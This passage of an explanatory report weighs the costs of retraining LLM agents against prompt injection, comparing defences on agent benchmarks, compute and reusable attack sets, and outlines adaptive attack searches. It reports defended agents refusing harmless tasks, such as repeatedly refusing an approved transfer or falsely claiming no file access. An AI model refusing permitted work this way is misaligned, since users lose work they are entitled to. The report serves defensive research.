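|---|---|
| Trained copies resist familiar families, but a withheld family succeeds about as often as against the untrained copy | Training teaches surface cues |
| Success on withheld families falls steadily as training covers more strategies | Stronger and more varied training closes the gap |
| Withheld families do little better than familiar ones, but success keeps rising with more attempts, and false facts work as well as before | The security boundary belongs outside the model |

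The last two results could occur together, since training might keep reducing ASR without ever making it low enough to protect a bank account.

The test would need more cases than most studies so far have used. Researchers need about 430 cases per copy to reliably distinguish an attack success rate of 5% from one of 10%, whereas SecPO's adaptive test on AgentDojo had 80. At the rate Chen and colleagues estimate for their cheaper version of that attack, 430 cases would cost about $1,100 per copy. Training a new copy for each withheld attack family would add to the cost.

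## What robust retraining costs

Suppose the developer of Dana's assistant retrains it, and it now ignores the stranger's email. The retraining may have four drawbacks. The assistant may get worse at ordinary work, such as finding a meeting time in an inbox with no attacks. It may refuse work it can still do because a legitimate email resembles an attack. Generating attacks and training on them takes computing time. And the developer may have to repeat the process when attackers find a new strategy or a better base model comes out.

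Shi and colleagues call robust retraining expensive but give no figures. Other researchers have measured how much ability agents lose after retraining, and their results range from no visible loss to an agent that can hardly finish a task.

### The highest estimate

Li and Zhao ran defended and undefended models on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and gave each agent at most ten steps per task. They recorded how often the agent's first output was not a valid tool call, and how often it completed the task:

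| Model | First step failed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, undefended | 3.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, StruQ | 77.3% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, SecAlign | 47.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B, undefended | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B, StruQ | 76.3% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B, SecAlign | 46.4% | 1.0% |

With SecAlign, every failed first step was a refusal. In one example, the user asked for a report in a documents folder, and the trained Llama replied that it couldn't access files, although its prompt listed the file tools. With StruQ, most failures were outputs that the agent's software couldn't read as a tool call. Both kinds of failure happened before the agent had read any outside text, so that text can't have caused them.

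If we take the figures at face value, the older methods lowered the task completion rate by 6 to 50 percentage points, and Meta-SecAlign lowered it by 1.0. Mistral with SecAlign would finish one task in 97, which would make it useless to Dana.

### Whether a completed task was a correct one

The main text of *The Autonomy Tax* counts a task as complete only if the agent finishes with the correct result, but an appendix describes the agent's software as recognising completion "even if wrong". The difference matters because an agent can easily stop with a wrong answer.

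The figures fit the looser definition. For each of the seven models, the completed tasks and the tasks that ran out of steps add up to 100%, so any run in which the agent stopped with a wrong answer must have been counted as completed. It is hard to believe that small models had no such runs out of 679.

Scores from other teams support this. He et al., who developed RETA, tested undefended Llama 3.1 8B on 97 clean AgentDojo tasks, and it passed the benchmark's own checks on 48.5% of them. Li and Zhao report 86.6% for the older Llama 3 8B, which is close to the 89.7% that Chen et al. measured for Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger and newer model. Different prompts and software can change an agent's score, but probably not by enough to explain the 38-point gap between the two Llama models.

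"Completed" in this study therefore most likely means that the agent stopped by itself within ten steps. Even by this measure, Mistral with SecAlign did poorly, running out of steps on 96 of its 97 tasks. For the other models, the true loss could be larger or smaller than the measured one, because some of the completed tasks may have been wrong before training and others may have been wrong after it.

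### Failing the first step and finishing anyway

StruQ's version of Llama failed its first step on 77.3% of tasks but still completed 80.4%, because the agent's software treats a refusal or an unreadable output as a recoverable error. It reports the failure to the model, suggests another approach and runs the model again. Each retry uses up one of the ten steps.

On whole tasks, this model failed its first step 75 times and started properly 22 times, yet it completed 78 tasks. It must have recovered from at least 56 of the 75 failed starts, even if it completed every task it started properly. Li and Zhao argue that retries run into the same failure because the incompetence is systematic. That can't be true of this model, although it fits Mistral with StruQ, which failed 74 first steps and completed only 14 tasks.

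Agents that recovered may not have done the task, either. The Llama model with StruQ ended 40 runs within two steps, but only 22 of its runs began with a valid action. In at least 18 runs, therefore, the agent failed its first step and then finished without a successful tool call. These runs count as completed, although an agent can hardly find a file or book a hotel that way.

The count of 18 relies on a table of run lengths that conflicts with the averages reported elsewhere in the paper. According to the table, the undefended Llama finished 45.4% of its runs within two steps, 28.9% in three to five, and 12.4% in six to nine, and used all ten in the rest. Its average therefore can't exceed 4.8 steps, but the paper reports 5.32. For six of the seven models, the reported average is outside the range the table allows, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

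Mistral with SecAlign had the worst result. It began 52 tasks with a valid action but completed only one task, so at least 51 runs failed after the first step. In one of them, the user asked the agent to check a bank balance and move $500 to savings if there was enough money. The agent checked the balance correctly, then refused nine times in a row to continue.

By that point, the agent had read tool results, some of which Li and Zhao had altered. At each step, they added, with 30% probability, a phrase that resembled an attack but asked for nothing harmful, to test whether the words alone would disturb the agent. Benign utility is usually measured without such phrases. Because Li and Zhao included them, the results mix lost ability with oversensitivity to suspicious words.

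### Causes other than the defence

Leftover formatting tags don't explain StruQ's failed first steps. Li and Zhao trained the model with special tags around instructions and data, but the agent's software expected a plain tool call, so they removed the tags before reading each output. When they inspected the failures by hand, most had other faults, such as refusals or badly structured calls.

The failures may also come from fine-tuning on ordinary answers, which can make a small model worse at producing tool calls whether or not the examples contain attacks. To separate this effect from that of the defence, the researchers would need to test a third copy of each model, fine-tuned on the same tasks and answers with the attacks removed. If that copy also failed its first steps, the developer could fix the problem by adding tool calls to the training data.

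The refusals may also come from the training examples. Li and Zhao's version of SecAlign seems to have rewarded refusing, unlike the published recipe, which might produce far fewer refusals.

Meta-SecAlign's small loss may understate the effect of training. The defended model started from Llama 3.1 8B, but the baseline is Llama 3 8B, and the study includes no undefended Llama 3.1 agent. If the newer model was better to begin with, training may have lowered task completion by more than the measured one percentage point. When the researchers put all tool results in the channel that Meta-SecAlign reserves for untrusted data, the model completed 89.7% of tasks, three points above the same baseline. With 97 tasks, the range from 85.6% to 89.7% is a difference of four tasks.

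### The lowest estimates

Chen and colleagues compared Qwen3.6-27B before and after training on nine benchmarks. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals:

| Benchmark | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, academic questions | 84.8% (84.1–85.4) | 83.9% | 84.6% (83.9–85.2) |
| GPQA Diamond, hard science | 81.3% (75.2–86.5) | 79.3% | 80.8% (74.6–86.0) |
| GSM8K, school maths | 97.3% (96.2–98.1) | 97.0% | 96.4% (95.3–97.4) |
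| Minerva Math, harder maths | 96.1% (95.5–96.6) | 94.8% | 95.8% (95.2–96.3) |
| AlpacaEval2, general requests | 80.6% (77.7–83.3) | 81.6% | 82.9% (80.1–85.4) |
| SEP, requests with data | 93.0% (92.5–93.5) | 93.9% | 94.3% (93.8–94.8) |
| AgentDojo, agent tasks | 89.7% (81.9–94.9) | 87.6% | 90.7% (83.1–95.7) |
| AgentDyn, open-ended agent tasks | 71.7% (58.6–82.5) | 76.7% | 71.7% (58.6–82.5) |
| DTaP, agent tasks under attack | 65.8% (63.6–67.9) | 70.0% | 74.5% (72.4–76.5) |

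The AlpacaEval2 and SEP figures are the shares of answers that a judge model preferred to a fixed reference answer. The others measure correct answers or completed tasks. DTaP measures utility under attack, so only the other eight figures show how SecPO affects performance on clean tasks.

On academic questions and maths, the intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large loss, but the evidence about agents is weaker. Of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, the model completes two fewer after Meta-SecAlign training and one more after SecPO training. The intervals don't rule out a true loss of five points after SecPO training. AgentDyn, where the agent must act on what it reads, has only 60 clean tasks and even wider intervals.

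SecPO's gain on DTaP is large compared with its margin of error. A hijacked agent often neglects the user's task, so resisting the attack can raise utility under attack even if performance without an attack stays the same. The retrained assistant could therefore be more useful to Dana on days when a stranger writes to her.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B are similar, although Chen and colleagues report no agent benchmarks for it. Its average over the six general benchmarks was 46.9% before training and 47.5% after SecPO. When they used the stronger attacks with Meta-SecAlign's loss, the model's AlpacaEval2 score fell from 23.7% to 19.4%, and switching to SecPO's loss brought it back to 23.7%. The intervals for the two scores overlap slightly, and the larger Qwen showed no such drop.

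Another form of adversarial training takes less compute but reduced the model's abilities much more. It adjusted ten vectors inside the model's input, which no real attacker could send, instead of searching for attack text. In the worst setting, Llama's MMLU-Pro score fell from 46.5% to 25.9% and its GSM8K score from 82.9% to 69.7%. The model was no safer against static attacks on SEP, which succeeded 2.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% after ordinary Meta-SecAlign training.

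### A loss that better training mostly removed

RETA's development gives an intermediate estimate. He and colleagues measured benign utility with AgentDojo's own checks, so their scores don't have the problem that affects *The Autonomy Tax*. The table shows how Qwen3-4B did on the 97 clean tasks after different kinds of training:

| Training | Benign utility | Tasks done |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60 |
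| Fine-tuning on rewritten runs | 49.5% | 48 |
| The same, with written reasoning | 54.6% | 53 |
| Reinforcement learning on static attacks only | 44.3% | 43 |
| Reinforcement learning on generated attacks | 55.7% | 54 |
| Full RETA | 60.8% | 59 |

After the first attempt at fine-tuning, the model completed 12 fewer tasks than the undefended model. Adding reasoning recovered five of those tasks, and the full method reduced the loss to one. On Llama 3.1 8B, the full method lowered benign utility from 48.5% to 45.4%, a loss of three tasks.

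Training on static attacks alone gave the lowest benign utility in the table. Replacing them with stronger, more varied generated attacks raised benign utility by 11 tasks and also lowered attack success. Each row is a single training run, so the exact gaps may not repeat, but the pattern suggests that some of the lost ability comes from poor training examples and isn't an unavoidable result of making the model resistant.

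RETA's loss of utility is clearer under adaptive attack. Across 240 attacked runs on Qwen, the RETA model completed the user's task in 55.8%, close to the undefended model's 57.5% but well below Meta-SecAlign's 69.2%. In those runs, RETA stopped 23 more attacks than Meta-SecAlign but left 32 more user tasks unfinished. On Llama, RETA's utility was slightly higher than Meta-SecAlign's, at 49.2% compared with 47.9%.

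Whether Dana should accept the Qwen result depends on what her assistant can do. If it can move money, preventing one theft may be worth a few unfinished summaries, but the tradeoff probably isn't worthwhile if it can only read a calendar.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Most of these studies used the same 97 tasks, so the results fit in one table. The scores from Li and Zhao most likely count runs in which the agent stopped, while the other scores count tasks it completed correctly.

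| Training | Model | Tasks before | Tasks after | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecAlign | Mistral 7B | 49 | 1 | Li and Zhao |
| StruQ | Mistral 7B | 49 | 14 | Li and Zhao |
| SecAlign | Llama 3 8B | 84 | 62 | Li and Zhao |
| RETA's first fine-tuning | Qwen3-4B | 60 | 48 | He and colleagues |
| StruQ | Llama 3 8B | 84 | 78 | Li and Zhao |
| RETA | Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 44 | He and colleagues |
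| Meta-SecAlign | Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 45 | He and colleagues |
| Meta-SecAlign | Qwen3.6-27B | 87 | 85 | Chen and colleagues |
| RETA | Qwen3-4B | 60 | 59 | He and colleagues |
| SecPO | Qwen3.6-27B | 87 | 88 | Chen and colleagues |
| Meta-SecAlign | Qwen3-4B | 60 | 63 | He and colleagues |

Model size only partly explains how well a model completes tasks after retraining. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model here, finished between 43 and 63 tasks depending on the training. Bad training can also hurt a large model. Llama 3.3 70B's completion rate on clean tasks fell to 15.5% when every training injection came at the end of the data. The base model matters too. After training with the same version of SecAlign, Llama 3 8B completed 22 fewer tasks, while Mistral, which is about the same size, completed 48 fewer.

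The training examples seem to matter most. Meta-SecAlign and SecPO train each model to prefer answers that its own undefended version wrote and that do the user's task. Training therefore gives the model little incentive to change how it writes or to start refusing. In the SecAlign version that Li and Zhao trained, at least some preferred answers were refusals. RETA's first fine-tuning trained the agent to imitate a fixed set of rewritten runs, while the full RETA method instead rewards it during training for finishing the user's task.

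No study changed only one of these factors, so this explanation is tentative. Still, the evidence is good enough to rule out a large loss as the normal result of retraining. Three teams tested Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo, using three models in total, and its effect ranged from two fewer completed tasks to three more.

### Needless refusals

An average score can hide refusals, because a model may improve on some tasks and refuse others that it used to do. Li and Zhao gave 500 harmless prompts to Meta-SecAlign's version of Llama 3.1 8B. It refused 0.2% when they arrived as ordinary user messages and 3.6% when they arrived in the untrusted channel, while the undefended model refused 0.6%. Even the 3.6% rate is far below that of StruQ's Llama, which refused 43 of 61 technical passages chosen to look suspicious.

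Agents can also fail in this way without openly refusing. He and colleagues inspected tasks that RETA's agent failed and found that it sometimes treated all tool output as unsafe, even when the task depended on that output. On clean tasks, it rejected harmless results, left out necessary details, or stopped early. If Dana asked such an assistant to pay an approved invoice, it might decline to use the account number because it came from an email.

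The same problem may affect commercial models. Chen and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.0, which completed 70.0% of AgentDyn's clean tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5 and 71.7% for the undefended Qwen3.6-27B. After inspecting the runs, they concluded that excessive refusals contributed substantially to Opus's lower score. Opus and GPT-5.5 both scored 93.8% on AgentDojo, so testing on that benchmark alone would have missed the difference.

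Outsiders can't tell from Claude's low AgentDyn score how much defensive training reduced its performance, because they have no undefended version to compare it with. The refusals might come from other safety training or from instructions that the researchers didn't see. Claude's caution also comes with better resistance to attacks, since static attacks on DTaP succeeded 2.2% of the time against it and 20.8% against GPT-5.5.

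### Computing time for attacks and training

Meta-SecAlign doesn't need to search for attacks, because it fills in templates before training starts. SecPO takes much more computation. For each of 19,157 training examples, Chen and colleagues tried 240 injections on the model being trained and kept the one with the best score. This required about 4.6 million attempts, each of which needed an answer from the model and a score from a judge.

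Training Llama 3.1 8B this way took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs. Half of the GPUs trained the model and half ran it under attack. The total is 288 GPU-hours, or $864 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour.

The GPU bill excludes the cost of using the commercial Gemini models that wrote and judged the injections. At a tenth of a cent each, 4.6 million judgments would cost $4,600, several times as much as the GPUs. The real price may be higher or lower, but a developer who budgets only for GPUs could miss most of the expense.

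The search is practical because many requests can run at once. Chen and colleagues also considered attacks like GCG that use the model's gradients. The fastest of these take about one GPU-minute per example, so attacking each example once would add roughly 320 GPU-hours. They consider a third option, training an attacking model alongside the defender, almost out of reach for anyone except the largest AI companies.

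RETA is close to that third option but doesn't train both models together. It trains an attacker against a frozen, undefended agent for 250 steps, then trains the defender on the successful attacks for another 250. He and colleagues used eight A100 GPUs, which are older than the H200, and describe 250 steps as a modest budget for training agents. The step count isn't directly comparable with SecPO's GPU-hours, because RETA has to run whole agent tasks with several tool calls each, while SecPO needs only single answers.

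An agent trained with RETA also uses more tokens and makes the user wait longer, because it writes out its reasoning before each tool call. This overhead is largest in AgentDojo's travel and workspace settings, where each step is already long. He et al. suggest shorter reasoning, or reasoning only when a tool's result looks ambiguous. That could save time, but attackers could then also target the agent's decision about when to reason.

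SecPO adds no reasoning step, so running the trained model takes about as much compute as running the original. Chen and colleagues also compressed the 27-billion-parameter model to fit on a single desktop graphics card with 32 GB of memory. They then added a small helper model that guesses several tokens ahead, which made text generation about 2.6 times as fast even though the helper had been built for the undefended Qwen. No static attack on AgentDojo or AgentDyn succeeded against the compressed version.

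### Reusing attacks that someone else has paid for

SecPO uses most of its compute to find injections, which a developer can save and reuse. Chen and colleagues used the injections from the Llama run to train Qwen3.6-27B, which took seven hours on eight H200 GPUs. These 56 GPU-hours were about a fifth of the GPU time for Llama, even though Qwen is more than three times as large. Because the Qwen run needed no new attack search, it also avoided the millions of calls to attacking and judging models.

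They have released the set for others to use. It also helped SecOPD, the method for models that reason before answering, when it replaced that method's original injections. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen3.6-27B:

| Test | Original injections | Released injections | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, Genetic Search | 86.7% | 34.4% | 2.5 times |
| DTaP, fixed attacks | 48.4% | 15.5% | 3.1 times |
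| SEP, PISmith | 9.0% | 0.4% | 22.5 times |

A developer therefore gets an attack success rate 2.5 to 22.5 times lower without generating new attacks. The 22.5 figure is less reliable because 0.4% of 1,024 tasks is about four successes, and a few more would change the ratio a lot. The reduction against Genetic Search is based on hundreds of successes in each column. Clean AgentDojo utility fell from 93.8% to 92.8%, a difference of one task.

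The undefended version of each new model still has to write a preferred and a rejected answer for every training example. For 19,157 examples, that is about 38,000 answers, far fewer than the 4.6 million attack attempts.

Saved attacks may also be less useful for training a new model, because the search found them by probing a different one. Training on them with Meta-SecAlign's loss protected Qwen much less than Llama against Genetic Search, although using SecPO's loss removed most of that difference. There is no test of the full search run directly on Qwen, so it is unclear how much protection a developer loses by reusing saved attacks.

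### Doing it again

A saved set helps most when the base model changes and the attacks stay the same. Chen and colleagues have released defended versions of Qwen3.8-27B, a newer base model, so moving a defence to the next model is practical at this size. When new attack strategies appear, however, the developer has to search again and retrain, as OpenAI does for its Atlas browser agent.

Each new version also needs testing. PISmith trains a new attacker for every model it tests, and Genetic Search makes up to 800 attempts per case. Because running every attack on all 420 cases was too expensive, He and colleagues limited their adaptive tests to 40 cases per model. Chen and colleagues say such tests were too expensive for them to check systematically how sensitive SecPO is to its training settings. The cheaper version of their AgentDojo attack costs under $200 per model, but a developer would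 want several kinds of attack and many more than 80 cases.

The measured costs cover only models of up to 27 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues describe the recipes that companies use at production scale as proprietary, so outsiders can't determine from their figures or RETA's what the same process costs for a frontier model. Multiplying SecPO's 288 GPU-hours by the ratio of model sizes would give a poor estimate, because larger models may need fewer examples or much stronger attacks, and a company may train against agents that run for hours.

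These experiments also don't measure what happens to a model that goes through many rounds of defensive training. If each round left the model unable to do 1% of the tasks it could do before that round, ten rounds would leave it unable to do almost 10% of the tasks it could originally do. The loss after any single round would probably be too small to detect on a benchmark of 97 tasks. To detect the accumulated loss, a developer would have to compare each new version with the original undefended model as well as with the previous version.
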